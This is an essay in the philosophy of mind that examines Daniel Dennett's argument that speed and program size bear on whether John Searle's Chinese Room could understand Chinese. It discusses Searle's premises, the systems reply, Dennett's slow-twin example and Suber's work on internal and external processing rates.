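# Dennett's speed and information reply to the Chinese Room: does understanding depend on real-time operation?

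## The Chinese Room and the ways speed might matter

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) about whether running a computer program could be enough to give something a mind. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room, follows a rule book for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters, and passes out answers that a native speaker would accept as correct. The man understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't either.

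One of the many replies to Searle from philosophers and computer scientists concerns speed. In his 1987 essay "Fast Thinking", the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a man working through such a program by hand would be hopelessly slow, and that slowness matters to intelligence. He also held that the program would have to be far larger than the rule book most readers picture. How much the point about speed damages Searle's argument depends on whether a very slow system would lack a mind or would have one and merely fail to impress us.

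### The room

Searle was targeting a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s. It answered questions about short stories by drawing on a stored outline (a "script") of what normally happens in a place such as a restaurant. Given a story in which a customer was served a burned hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, though this was not stated in the story. Some AI researchers took such answers to show that the program literally understood the story.

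In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) proposed to test that idea by doing the program's work himself. He imagines receiving three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for correlating the symbols by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. After some practice, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. To a reader outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands the English, while the Chinese is still just squiggles to him.

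Searle was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that an appropriately programmed computer literally has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the core of his case is a reduction to absurdity. If strong AI is true, then there is a program for Chinese that any system could come to understand Chinese by running. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

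Searle anticipated the objection that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed that it does, and gave his own partial understanding of German as an example, but he thought the computer's understanding was "zero."

### The three premises

Searle restated the argument in 1984 with three premises, and Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, presented them as axioms for the readers of a popular science magazine:

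1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols by shape, without regard to meaning.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics. A thought about an election is about that election.
3. Syntax by itself does not constitute semantics and does not suffice for it.

It follows that programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that machines cannot think, which Searle rejected because he counted the brain as a machine that thinks. He also left open whether someone could build a thinking artefact from other materials. He was arguing against the view that thinking is just running the right program, and that anything running it must therefore think.

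Nearly all the dispute is about the third premise, and the room is the evidence for it. Searle also supported the premise by arguing that nothing in the shuffling itself makes one reading of the symbols the right one. The man could get bored and decide to treat them as moves in a chess game, and someone looking through the window could read them as stock-market predictions.

His critics answer that a running program is more than syntax, because it is a physical process with physical effects. David Chalmers made the point with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells: recipes are syntactic, syntax does not suffice for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, and so following a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake. The parody shows that the three premises, as worded, concern programs in the abstract, while the thing that might have a mind is a program being run by a physical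 system at some speed. It doesn't prove that running a program produces meaning.

### The systems reply and the man who memorises everything

The most common objection in Searle's day was the systems reply. Its defenders grant that the man does not understand Chinese, but they regard him as one component of a system, comparable to a computer's central processor. The system also includes the rule book, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper for his intermediate results. They hold that the whole system understands Chinese.

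Searle answered by having the man memorise the rules and symbols and do all the calculations in his head. He can then leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, but he still doesn't know which squiggle is the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle reasoned that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the system, because it is now just a part of him.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that modules in our brains solve the equations needed for catching a cricket ball, although most people who catch one could not solve them if asked. Similarly, something inside the man might understand Chinese even though he, the English speaker, does not. Memorising also moves the work into the man's head without reducing the number of steps, so anyone who found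 the room too slow to be a fair test should find the man outdoors too slow as well.

Defenders of the virtual mind reply, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, suggest that a running program may create a new mind distinct from both the man and the whole system. In that case, we could not tell from the man's ignorance of Chinese whether this other mind understands it.

### Why the slow room counts as running the same program

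Searle's argument depends on the man and the computer carrying out the same computation. If the man were running a different program, or only part of one, we could conclude nothing about the computer from his failure to understand. The standard theory of computation supports Searle on this point because it leaves out how long a computation takes.

The usual model of computation is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, such as printing a 0 and moving one square to the left. If there is no input along the way, a run of the machine is a list of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The rules determine each state from the one before, so sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ). The list gives the order of the steps but not their durations. Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, notes that the Turing machine formalism doesn't specify how much real time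 a step takes, although theorists can construct formalisms that do. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, writes that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps, and it would still be the same computation.

A chip that performs a billion steps a second finishes a run of a billion steps in one second. A man who performs one step a second, without sleeping, needs nearly 32 years. If both go through the same states in the same order, both have run the same program.

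The best-known guarantees in computer science also leave out speed. Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who opposed Searle in Scientific American (1990), observed that a standard digital computer can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs, given the right program, a large enough memory and "sufficient time". This guarantees the correct output but sets no limit on how long the computer takes to produce it. Searle used a similar equivalence to dismiss the idea that brain-like parallel machines might escape his argument, pointing out that a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel machine can. He was right about that, but the serial machine may take far longer.

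Searle remarked that one could in principle make a computer out of old beer cans, wires and windmills. Computational functionalists, who hold that the right computational organisation suffices for a mind whatever the material, have to accept that such a computer could have a mind. They also seem bound to accept slow minds, if a slow run is the same computation as a fast one.

A functionalist who wants to deny the slow room a mind must therefore add something to the abstract computation. They could treat timing as part of what a system computes, as Ritchie and Klein do in *Computing in the nick of time* for machines that have to meet deadlines. Because the formalism leaves out time, we can't use it to decide whether duration matters to minds, and it doesn't follow that a computing brain is timeless. Miłkowski thinks critics who draw that conclusion confuse the formal model with the physical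 thing that implements it, and points out that psychologists routinely use reaction times to work out how the mind processes information.

### Understanding, intelligence and consciousness

Part of the difficulty is that "mind" covers several things, and speed could matter to one of them without mattering to the rest.

In this dispute, understanding is grasping what words mean. Searle came to tie it closely to consciousness, and by 2010 he described the room as a demonstration that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality" (intentionality is the property of being about something). Dennett does not tie understanding to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original 1980 argument does not directly support Searle's shift toward consciousness, and that someone could consistently hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness.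 Conversely, a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding any language.

Intelligence is a capacity to work out what to do. Seth describes it as mainly about doing, in the sense of achieving complex goals by flexible means. He contrasts it with consciousness, which is mainly about being, since a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Dennett's notion of intelligence is practical and includes a time limit, because a creature counts as intelligent only if it works out what to do in time to do it.

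A pedestrian who freezes in front of a lorry may fully understand what is coming, and be conscious of it, but work out which way to jump too late. Her practical intelligence fails for a moment while her understanding stays intact. Similarly, extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do might reasonably call us dim, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, their speed would show nothing about whether we understand the languages we speak.

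Dennett's best-supported conclusion is about intelligence and Searle's is about understanding, so Dennett could be right that the room is not intelligent without answering Searle's question. To connect the two, he would need a further argument that nothing could understand a language without being quick enough to use it. The pedestrian is some evidence against the simplest form of this claim, though her lapse lasted only a moment, and a creature that never acted in time would be a harder case.

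### Four claims about speed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the writers who point to the room's slowness into two groups. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Tim Maudlin think it shows that our intuitions about the room are unreliable. Dennett thinks it marks a real difference between the man and a fast computer. The idea of a real difference is ambiguous, and it helps to separate four claims.

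- The intuition claim: the room's slowness makes us deny understanding that may be there. For example, a woman who took her Chinese pen-friend to understand her letters changes her mind on learning that a clerk spent thirty years on each reply.
- The feasibility claim: only sufficiently fast hardware can in fact produce normal human behaviour. A man with a rule book could not steer a robot across a busy road, for instance, because the traffic would hit it before he had finished the first page.
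- The relative-speed claim: having a mind requires keeping pace with one's surroundings. On this view a creature that takes a day to notice a predator has no mind in an ordinary forest, but it might have one on a planet where predators take a month to pounce.
- The absolute-speed claim: below some fixed rate there is no understanding or consciousness, whatever the surroundings. A brain that took a year over each nerve impulse would then feel nothing, even if the whole world around it had slowed in proportion.

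None of these claims implies the next, though it is easy to assume otherwise. The intuition claim is about the people who judge the room. They could be biased against slow systems whether or not a slow system could behave normally, so the feasibility claim does not follow. The feasibility claim is about engineering. If only fast hardware can steer a robot through traffic, a slow system would fail at steering, but it would lack a mind only if having a mind requires that sort of success, which is what the relative-speed claim adds. The relative-speed claim sets no fixed minimum, so a system can satisfy it however slow it is, provided its world is slow enough, whereas the absolute-speed claim rules the same system out.

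The absolute-speed claim is also distinct from other ideas about time and consciousness. In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, Bennett (2026) argues that whether a machine can be conscious depends partly on when it computes. His formal point is that two conditions can each hold at some moment within a window of time without ever holding together. His worry is about whether the ingredients of an experience occur at once. This problem can arise even on a fast chip, if it handles the ingredients in turn, and the argument sets no minimum number of steps per second.

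The claims have different implications for the room. If the intuition claim is true, our confidence that the room doesn't understand Chinese is partly a reaction to its slowness. The room may then understand Chinese, but exposing a bias against a conclusion does not establish the conclusion. The feasibility claim casts doubt on Searle's stipulation that the man's answers pass for a native speaker's, since native speakers do not take decades to reply, but it leaves open whether the room understands the questions it eventually answers. If the relative-speed claim is true, whether the room understands depends on what it has to keep up with. Exchanging letters with a patient correspondent requires less speed than dealing with traffic. If the absolute-speed claim is true and a man working by hand falls below the minimum speed, the room does not understand, and Searle's conclusion about it is right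 for a reason he did not give.

Searle would also have been right to reject strong AI as he defined it, because if a mind needs a minimum speed as well as the right program, the program alone is not enough. He made a similar point in 1990, when he said that a computer might conceivably give off consciousness as it gives off heat, but that any such effect would come from the physical medium, which strong AI treats as irrelevant. A defender of machine minds can accept this and fall back on the view that the right program suffices when it runs fast enough. The Chinese Room does not refute that view, because the man in the room runs the program too slowly to test it.

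## One program on two machines, one of them a million times slower

In *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett (1987) defended the fallback view that the right program gives a machine a mind, provided the machine runs it fast enough. He added that organic brains may turn out to be the only machines fast enough, which sounds like a concession to Searle. He thought a believer in strong AI could consistently accept both claims, and he spent much of the chapter trying to show how.

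### Two conclusions that sound alike

Dennett had noticed that many of Searle's supporters were surer of his conclusion than of the steps leading to it. He suspected that some of them were confusing it with a more defensible neighbour, so he set the two side by side and labelled them with initials:

- (S) No computer program by itself could ever be enough to produce what a human brain produces, namely mental phenomena with intentional content.
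- (D) Nobody could program an electronic digital computer to do what a human brain does when it controls the swift, intelligent, intentional activity of a normal person.

In both propositions, the brain has special causal powers. In (S) this is the power to have thoughts that are about something, while in (D) it is the power to control a body quickly enough to catch a falling cup or answer a question before the questioner leaves.

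Dennett took Searle to mean by (S) that no running, physical machine could have a mind purely because of the program it embodies. He set aside the reading in which "by itself" refers to a program lying unused on a shelf, because that makes (S) trivial: such a program can't even add 2 and 2.

Dennett wasn't convinced that (D) was true, but he thought it was a coherent empirical claim. A computer-driven robot would refute it by getting through an ordinary day as deftly as a person does. He thought (S), as Searle meant it, was incoherent, because the power Searle had in mind would make no difference that an outside observer could detect.

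Neither proposition follows from the other. If every electronic computer were too slow to control a body, (D) would be true, but (S) would still be false if some faster material running the same program had a mind because of that program. Searle's own position was close to the reverse. He held (S) but was willing to suppose that a silicon device could match a brain's behaviour in real time, which would make (D) false. Dennett therefore expected less of the machines than Searle did, although he was the one defending machine minds.

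### Flatland, parallel hardware and the inside of a neuron

Dennett based his case for (D) on arguments that he called inconclusive. In each, he grants that some unpromising kind of hardware could do the brain's work in principle, then asks how long it would take.

Dennett starts with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 fantasy about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that such beings are impossible, because intelligence needs a richly interconnected brain, and on a flat surface you can't connect even five things, each to all the others, without two wires crossing. The geometry is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Dennett cites the mathematicians John von Neumann and John Conway, who showed that a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, can exist in two dimensions. A designer can put the equivalent of a traffic light where two wires would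 cross, so that the signals take turns. Flat brains are therefore possible, but they are slow because signals have to wait. Dennett concludes that nothing without a third dimension could control behaviour as fast as ours.

Dennett writes that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, and he includes a time limit in his practical notion of it.

Serial computers, which do one thing at a time, raise the same problem, and almost all computers in the 1980s were serial. Dennett reported the common view that they would take far too long at tasks such as recognising patterns and searching memory, even if their signals travelled at the speed of light across microscopic distances. The brain has millions, perhaps billions, of channels working at once. Dennett inferred that only massively parallel hardware could control a human body in real time, which he considered scientifically likely but did not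 claim to have proved.

Parallel hardware needn't be organic, though. Signals travel far faster in electronic circuits than in nerve fibres, so an electronic parallel machine might be faster than any brain. In reply, Dennett cited the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who estimated that the brain averages 10¹⁵ operations per second, a hundred thousand times the rate of the parallel machines of the day. The computing speed a given sum could buy had risen a hundred-thousandfold in 35 years. At that pace, affordable hardware would match the brain's speed in about another 35 years, although Sejnowski doubted that existing electronics could reach it and thought optical computing might be needed.

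Electronic chips reached that speed on roughly that schedule. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second in 2022, and a single chip of the kind that runs large AI models can now perform about 10¹⁵ per second at reduced precision. The comparison is loose because a multiplication on a chip is not the same as an "operation" in a brain. Dennett also warned that Sejnowski's figure might be too low by orders of magnitude.

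His reason for the warning was the most speculative part of the case. The biologist Jacques Monod had written about the "cybernetic" power of a cell containing hundreds or thousands of molecular devices. If a neuron uses its enzymes to compute when to fire, it is a tiny computer, and a chip that imitates it has to imitate the molecules too. The chip's parts are bigger than molecules and may therefore be slower, so the imitation could fall behind the real neuron even though electronic signals travel much faster than nerve impulses.

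The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told Dennett in conversation that this could not work. The molecules may be quick, but a neuron can use their results only by turning them into spikes, which are far larger and more powerful. The signal would have to spread by diffusion and grow on the way, which would lose all the time saved by the small scale. Other neuroscientists were less sure that diffusion was the only route, but they had no worked-out alternative. Dennett judged the argument from Monod to be inconclusive at best and probably hopeless.

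Dennett kept a weaker point, that imitating a process can take longer than the process itself. Meteorologists in 1987 knew the equations for the weather, but their fastest supercomputers couldn't run them accurately in time for a useful forecast. Brains might be as hard to imitate. In that case, having the right program would not be enough, unless we count a program as right only if it runs in time to deal with its inputs and outputs. Dennett asks us to imagine someone defending President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, by saying that engineers could definitely write the control software, though it would run a thousand times too slowly and take about a week to do a calculation needed within ten minutes.

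Comparing a mind to a missile shield works well for anyone who thinks a mind has a job to do by a deadline, since a shield's only purpose is to intercept missiles in time. Searle would deny that minds are like this, so the comparison illustrates Dennett's view of intelligence without giving Searle a reason to adopt it.

Dennett was more confident by the end of the chapter than at the start. He wrote that if he ever saw something moving about the world with the real-time cleverness of the robot C-3PO in *Star Wars*, he would bet a considerable sum that an organic brain was controlling it. That bet looks less safe now that there are self-driving cars.

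### The slow twin

(D) is about which machines anyone could build. To explain how speed bears on having a mind, Dennett imagines two machines that run the same program, one about a million times more slowly than the other. The slower machine is made of beer cans tied together with string, Searle's favourite materials.

If the fast machine takes two seconds to answer a question, the slow one takes two million seconds, or about 23 days. A flinch that takes the fast machine a fifth of a second takes the slow one more than two days. Ten minutes of thought on the fast machine would take 19 years on the slow one. But both machines go through the same steps in the same order and give the same answers.

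Dennett's inference runs as follows:

1. The two machines run the same program, and in that sense they have the same capabilities.
2. Purely because it is faster, one machine can guide a moving body through the real world, and the other cannot.
3. The power to guide a body is the sort of causal power that matters to having a mind.
4. We may therefore say that the fast machine is literally a mind while withholding "that honorific" from its slow twin.

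Everyone in the dispute can accept the first two steps. The argument depends mainly on the third, which Dennett defends by attacking Searle's alternative rather than by using the example of the twins.

Dennett concludes only that we *may* withhold the title from the slow machine. He doesn't say that we would be wrong to grant it. He is firmer about fast machines, saying that a computer with the right program literally has a mind if it is fast enough to work with the senses and muscles of a body, whether organic or robotic. This is a sufficient condition for having a mind, and showing that everything slower lacks one would take a further argument.

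"Honorific" is also an odd word for a fact about a machine, because an honorific is a title that other people confer and can choose to grant more or less freely. Searle had complained in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that on Dennett's view nothing literally has intrinsic mental states, and that when we credit someone with beliefs we are only taking a "stance" towards their behaviour. A reader who accepts that description of Dennett will see little difference between the slow machine's lacking a mind and our having no good reason to treat it as having one, while Searle sees an enormous difference.

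Dennett rules out the absolute-speed claim by denying that any critical level of sheer speed creates "some mysterious emergent effect". He thinks speed matters only relative to the surroundings, because relative speed allows a creature and its environment to act on each other in the right sequence. He adds that slowing the outside world enough would have the same effect as speeding up the machine, "if that made sense".

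### A mind that depends on its surroundings

It is easy enough to make sense of it on paper. Suppose that a response takes N operations, that the machine performs r operations per second, and that the response is useless after T seconds. The machine keeps up if

N/r ≤ T.

The slow twin performs only r/1,000,000 operations per second, so it needs 1,000,000 × N/r seconds and misses the deadline. If everything outside it also takes a million times as long, the deadline becomes 1,000,000 × T. The two factors cancel, so the slow twin meets this longer deadline if and only if the fast twin meets the original one.

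In that world, a car that would travel at 50 kilometres an hour in ours moves about 1.2 metres a day, and a cup knocked off a metre-high table takes five days to reach the floor. The beer-can machine has plenty of time to catch the cup. By Dennett's test, the machine literally has a mind there, but if we moved it back to our world, we could again deny that it has one, although nothing inside it had changed.

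Dennett accepted this consequence for intelligence. He wrote that an intelligence slowed a hundredfold in a universe slowed a hundredfold would lose nothing, but that on arriving in our universe it would be "worse than moronic". (He also wondered in passing whether some patients with Parkinson's disease have impaired minds or only slowed ones.)

A thing can gain or lose a property when only its surroundings change. A white hare that is well camouflaged on snow becomes conspicuous on grass, though the hare itself is no different. If intelligence is the capacity to cope, it is reasonable to ask what a creature has to cope with.

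Understanding is a harder case. Suppose the slow twin is twelve days into composing a reply to a letter about a burned hamburger when the world outside returns to its usual pace. If understanding depended on keeping up with the world, the machine would stop understanding the letter mid-sentence, without any change in its processing or the words it produced. The only obvious loss would be its ability to react to events in time, such as by avoiding traffic.

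Many philosophers hold that the meaning of a thought depends on things outside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1981 that a brain kept in a vat and fed by a computer could not wonder whether it was a brain in a vat, because its words would have no connection with real brains or vats. But this sort of dependence doesn't help Dennett much. The slow twin could have all the right connections with hamburgers, through cameras and a robot arm, and they would be the same as the fast twin's except that they would operate late.

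Whether a machine is fast enough also depends on what it is doing. Taking twenty-three days to reply would be far too slow for conversation but tolerable in a game of chess by post. Dennett chooses the control of a body as his standard. That is sensible for a robot, but Searle's room has no body to control. It only has to answer written questions, and Searle sets no deadline for the answers.

### Is speed part of the essence of a mind?

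Dennett considered whether AI would have failed if (D) were true. He thought the answer depended on what AI was for. An engineer who wanted to build a humanoid robot would be deeply disappointed to learn that no computer would ever be fast enough. A scientist who wanted to understand the mind would find it harder to run realistic experiments, but she could still claim to have "uncovered the essence of mentality". Dennett thought the engineering failure would be no more theoretically interesting than a failure to construct a gall bladder out of atoms.

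This seems to clash with his remark that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. If a theory can capture the essence of a mind even when every machine that embodies the theory runs too slowly, then speed appears not to be part of that essence.

One way to reconcile the remarks is to read "time is of the essence" in its contractual sense, in which a late delivery breaks the agreement even if the goods are perfect.

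The program is then like the goods, and a theory of mind describes the program. A machine has to run fast enough for the theory to apply to its dealings with the world. Similarly, a weather model that takes a week to work out tomorrow's weather is useless for forecasting, but it may still be a correct account of how weather works.

That makes Dennett consistent, but it leaves him open to an objection. If the program contains everything that a theory of mind needs to describe, the slow machine has all of it and lacks an environment that suits its speed. A functionalist could reasonably say that the machine has a mind it can't use here. Dennett allows us to withhold the title, but that doesn't rule out the functionalist's description or give us much reason to prefer Dennett's.

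He thought that AI researchers had a more interesting reason to hope that the brain's molecular details didn't matter, because their method was to leave things out. For example, the designers of a system that plans actions might replace all of vision with a stand-in that delivers one of only 256 possible reports, or eight bits of information. They are betting that planning doesn't depend on the details they omit. If a model had to include details at the level of the neuron or below to get good results, many such bets would fail, and traditional AI would have no short cut to understanding the mind, in addition to its problem with speed.

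### From understanding to quickness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that Dennett has changed the subject from understanding to quickness. Suppose we grant all of Dennett's claims about the slow twin, then speed up the man in the room until he answers each question in two seconds. He shuffles the same symbols by the same rules, and he still doesn't know which one means "hamburger". If his ignorance was a good reason to deny that the program produces understanding, it is still a good reason however fast he works.

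Searle had allowed for fast machines years before "Fast Thinking" appeared. In the 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett introduced the term "control powers" for the causal powers that a running program has once it is connected to the world. He pointed out that a computer in charge of an oil refinery really controls the refinery and doesn't just simulate controlling it. He reported that Searle had admitted in conversation that a program on a silicon chip, or even on a beer-can contraption "suitably sped up", could in principle duplicate the control powers of a human brain. Searle replied that there was nothing absurd about a beer-can robot that behaved exactly like a human being but had no mental states.

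In 1987 Dennett quoted a personal communication in which Searle said that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant". Searle was flatly rejecting the third step in the argument about the twins. He can agree that the fast machine does something the slow one can't, but still deny that it has any more of a mind.

Searle took the same view of impressive performance in general. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he discussed chess programs, which succeed by scanning millions of positions very quickly. He compared them to motorcycles, which are faster than any sprinter but don't help us understand how people run. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, whose book review had prompted the letter, agreed that success doesn't prove a program relevant to psychology. But he suggested that it may be a precondition, since he would not easily believe that a program that failed was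 relevant. Dennett could similarly suggest that speed may be a precondition for having a mind. That would give him a reason to doubt that the slow machine has one, but it wouldn't show that the fast machine does.

Dennett used the point about speed to separate (D) from (S), so that people who found (D) plausible would stop counting its plausibility in favour of (S). He didn't offer the point as a complete refutation. His direct answer to Searle's three premises comes at the end of the chapter, and speed has only a small part in it.

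Dennett rejects the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. He says the right program running on a suitably fast machine is sufficient for "derived intentionality", and that there is no other kind. A shopping list has derived intentionality because it is about eggs only if somebody uses it to buy eggs. Searle thinks the shopper's own thoughts are about eggs intrinsically, without depending on anyone else, and Dennett denies that anything has meaning in this way. He therefore also rejects the premise that minds have mental contents, in Searle's sense.

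This answer barely depends on the words "suitably fast". A shopping list that took 23 days to write is as much about eggs as one that took ten seconds. If derived meaning is the only kind, it seems the slow twin's symbols could have it too, at least for anyone patient enough to use them.

Dennett's objection to the remaining premise, that programs are purely formal, raises a different problem for his example. He notes that courts were then arguing over whether two programs with different code count as the same program if they do the same things in the world. If details of the physical machine are part of a program's identity, he says, then a program is not a purely formal object. But if speed were one of those details, the fast and slow twins would be running different programs. The example works only if Dennett identifies the program by its formal description, as Searle does.

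The two men returned to the chapter in 1995, again in The New York Review of Books. Dennett claimed he had shown in the chapter why all three premises were false. Searle reread it and said he had found no serious attempt to attack them. He also complained that Dennett had turned a claim about semantics into a claim about consciousness. He said his point was that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, consciously or unconsciously.

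### Powers that nobody else could detect

Dennett's best argument against Searle starts from a device that Searle was willing to grant, one made of silicon that matches a brain's behaviour in real time. Dennett asks how anybody could find out whether such a device lacked a mind. This argument has little to do with the slower machine.

Searle called it an empirical question whether silicon chips can produce intentionality. If surgeons found chips in your head, you would know that they can, because you know from your own case that you have intentionality. But the discovery wouldn't settle the matter for anyone else, and if the chips were in a stranger's head, you would have no reason to think that the stranger had a mind. Dennett found this a strange empirical question, since no shared evidence could bear on it. He asked how Searle could then be so sure that other people have minds. Perhaps,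 Dennett suggested, the brains of left-handed people only mimic the control powers of brains with real intentionality. Asking left-handers wouldn't help, because they would say the same thing either way.

In 1982 he had made the point by analogy with food. Anything that has all the relevant causal powers of food, such as preventing starvation and sustaining growth, is food. Similarly, he argued, a device with all the control powers of a brain would be a working artificial brain, and its owner would have a mind in the only sense that makes any sense.

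Searle answered that the same outward effects can have different inner causes. A steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed. Searle went further in the paper that Dennett discusses in "Fast Thinking", saying that a robot could function successfully in the world and still be "a total zombie", with no inner life. On his view, the powers that produce mental states are distinct from those that produce behaviour, and behaviour implies nothing about mental states.

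The locomotives don't quite meet Dennett's challenge. Anyone who looks inside can tell steam from electricity, and Dennett counted internal processes as part of a thing's behaviour, down to what its RNA is doing. Searle could reply that neurons and chips look different inside too, but looking won't tell us whether the difference matters to having a mind. There is a similar gap in his 1990 letter, where he says that an artificial mind needn't be made of neurons, just as an aeroplane needn't be made of feathers, so long as it shares the relevant causal power. We can check whether an aeroplane flies, but Searle offers no comparable way to check whether a machine is conscious.

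This doesn't prove Searle wrong. There may be facts about consciousness that no outside test can settle, and Dennett's argument will persuade only those who think that a difference nobody else could detect isn't a real one. Searle regarded that assumption as a form of behaviourism and thought his room had already refuted it. Speed can't resolve their disagreement, because the zombie is exactly as fast as the person.

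### The rate inside and the rate outside

Dennett concluded that Searle's real subject was consciousness, but set it aside for another occasion. In *Mind and Baud Rate* (1989), Peter Suber, then a philosopher at Earlham College, took up the question this left open. He used "baud rate" for the speed at which the parts of a system, whether neurons, circuits or people, exchange information.

Suber pointed out that for Dennett intelligence is a relation between an organism and its environment. This view is attractive because it removes some of the mystery, but an organism can't act successfully unless something like intelligence has already emerged from the activity of its neurons. Suber therefore distinguished an external rate from an internal one. Combined with other conditions, the external rate lets a creature survive in a changing environment, and the internal rate is enough to "turn the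 light on", a phrase he adapted from Dennett's description of how consciousness seems from the inside.

The pedestrian who freezes in front of the lorry meets the internal rate but not the external one. "Fast Thinking" explains why she is in danger, but it doesn't explain what keeps her conscious.

Suber asked what would happen to a mind if we could turn down the speed of the brain's electricity and chemistry with a knob. The mind might stop at a definite point, or it might fade gradually. It might also stay just as sharp and only become slower, a possibility he added to the essay in 2000. He gave examples of physical systems where speed matters and where it doesn't. A slow computer can run the same software as a fast one and do the same work, but a balloon shrinks when we cool it because air pressure depends on how fast the molecules move. Minds emerge from the activity of many parts, but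 we can't tell from that alone whether they are more like software or more like air pressure.

Suber argued that if Dennett is right that only relative speed counts, intelligence has no minimum internal rate. He illustrated this with a mind made of pails and pennies. Instead of pulses passing between neurons, someone carries pennies at walking pace between pails that may be light years apart. Carrying one penny a single light year would take over 200 million years, so about sixty such trips could have been made in sequence since the Big Bang. With the right pattern of exchanges and a slow enough environment, this system could also be an intelligence.

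Suber accepted that much of the natural world would become eligible for intelligence, since its parts exchange information. But he didn't think we should expect to find minds in swamps or anthills, because only an extremely small share of the possible patterns would support one. He also argued that if internal speed makes no difference, much of the appeal of Searle's room comes from an irrelevant feature, its slowness.

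Dennett's chapter doesn't settle whether the slow twin has any experience during the 23 days it spends on a reply. His reasons for caring about speed all concern what a creature can do in time. They explain why the slow twin can't cross a road, which is a separate question. On experience, he says only that sheer speed has no mysterious effect, and he gives no argument for this.

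## A program of realistic size worked by hand, and a table of ready answers

Dennett complained about the size of Searle's program before he complained about its speed. The two complaints are connected, because a man usually needs longer to work through a bigger program. But size is a separate objection because it concerns what the room contains rather than what it can do in time. If Dennett is right about size, most readers who look for something in the room that might understand Chinese are imagining only a small fraction of what would be there.

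### Bits of paper and the Library of Congress

Dennett's *The milk of human intentionality* (1980), a commentary printed with Searle's original paper, introduced the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment built to draw out a particular intuition. Dennett objected that Searle's pump worked by misleading people about the case they were judging, but he did not object to intuition pumps in general. *Intuition Pumps*, his chapter in a 1995 collection, counted Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon among the great ones.

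The thought experiment is misleading mostly about scale. In 1981 Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reprinted Searle's paper in their anthology *The Mind's I*, with a commentary that accused him of covertly swapping one program for another. He begins with Schank's limited story program, which a person could work through by hand in days, weeks or months of tedium, and then moves without comment to a program that passes the Turing test, meaning that someone exchanging typed messages with it can't tell it from a human being. Hofstadter and Dennett thought the second program would fill millions of pages, or even billions. They concluded that nearly all the understanding must lie in the pages and practically none in the man. Searle's suggestion that the man might memorise everything also looks odd on this scale, since most people find it hard to memorise even a paragraph.

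Searle reviewed the anthology in The New York Review of Books in April 1982 and pointed out that the editors had misquoted him five times, giving his phrase "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper". He said their argument rested on the misquotation, because he had always assumed a very large number of bits. In an exchange in the same publication that June, Dennett apologised but said he did not need to change anything else in the commentary, because "bits of paper" still made the program sound negligible. He invited readers to picture the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff, and to ask whether that system might have powers that the man lacks.

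Dennett was still objecting to the phrase three decades later, according to a Times Higher Education review of his 2013 book, *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. But the misquotation matters less than either man suggested, because both accepted that the program was enormous and disagreed about whether its size made any difference.

### More than four centuries for one token

People have worked programs by hand, but only small ones. In the 1940s Alan Turing wrote a chess program for what he called a paper machine, a person who follows written instructions and need not know that the symbols are chess moves. Playing it against a colleague in 1952, he took about half an hour over each move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a larger, fictional case, a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and act as the parts of a computer.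 Each student does a little binary arithmetic and passes the result to a neighbour. After four hours they have translated one sentence from Portuguese into Russian, though none of them learns this until the next day. One student working alone without sleep would have needed nearly eight months.

Programs that converse now exist, so we can estimate how much work Searle's man would have to do. A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. Suppose the man has a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Such a model is small by current standards. It can chat in Chinese about everyday matters, though a determined questioner would expose its failings.

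For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total. That is about two operations per parameter, or 14 billion per token. At one operation a second, without a break, the man needs

14,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,557,600 seconds per year ≈ 444 years

for each token.

He also has to process the question, which takes about as long per token as producing the reply. If the question is twenty tokens long, he will work for nearly 9,000 years before he can write the first token of his reply. A fifty-token reply will be ready roughly 30,000 years after he receives the question. In practice he would take even longer, because few people can multiply two long decimals in a second. Hofstadter and Dennett had guessed one answer per century, "with luck".

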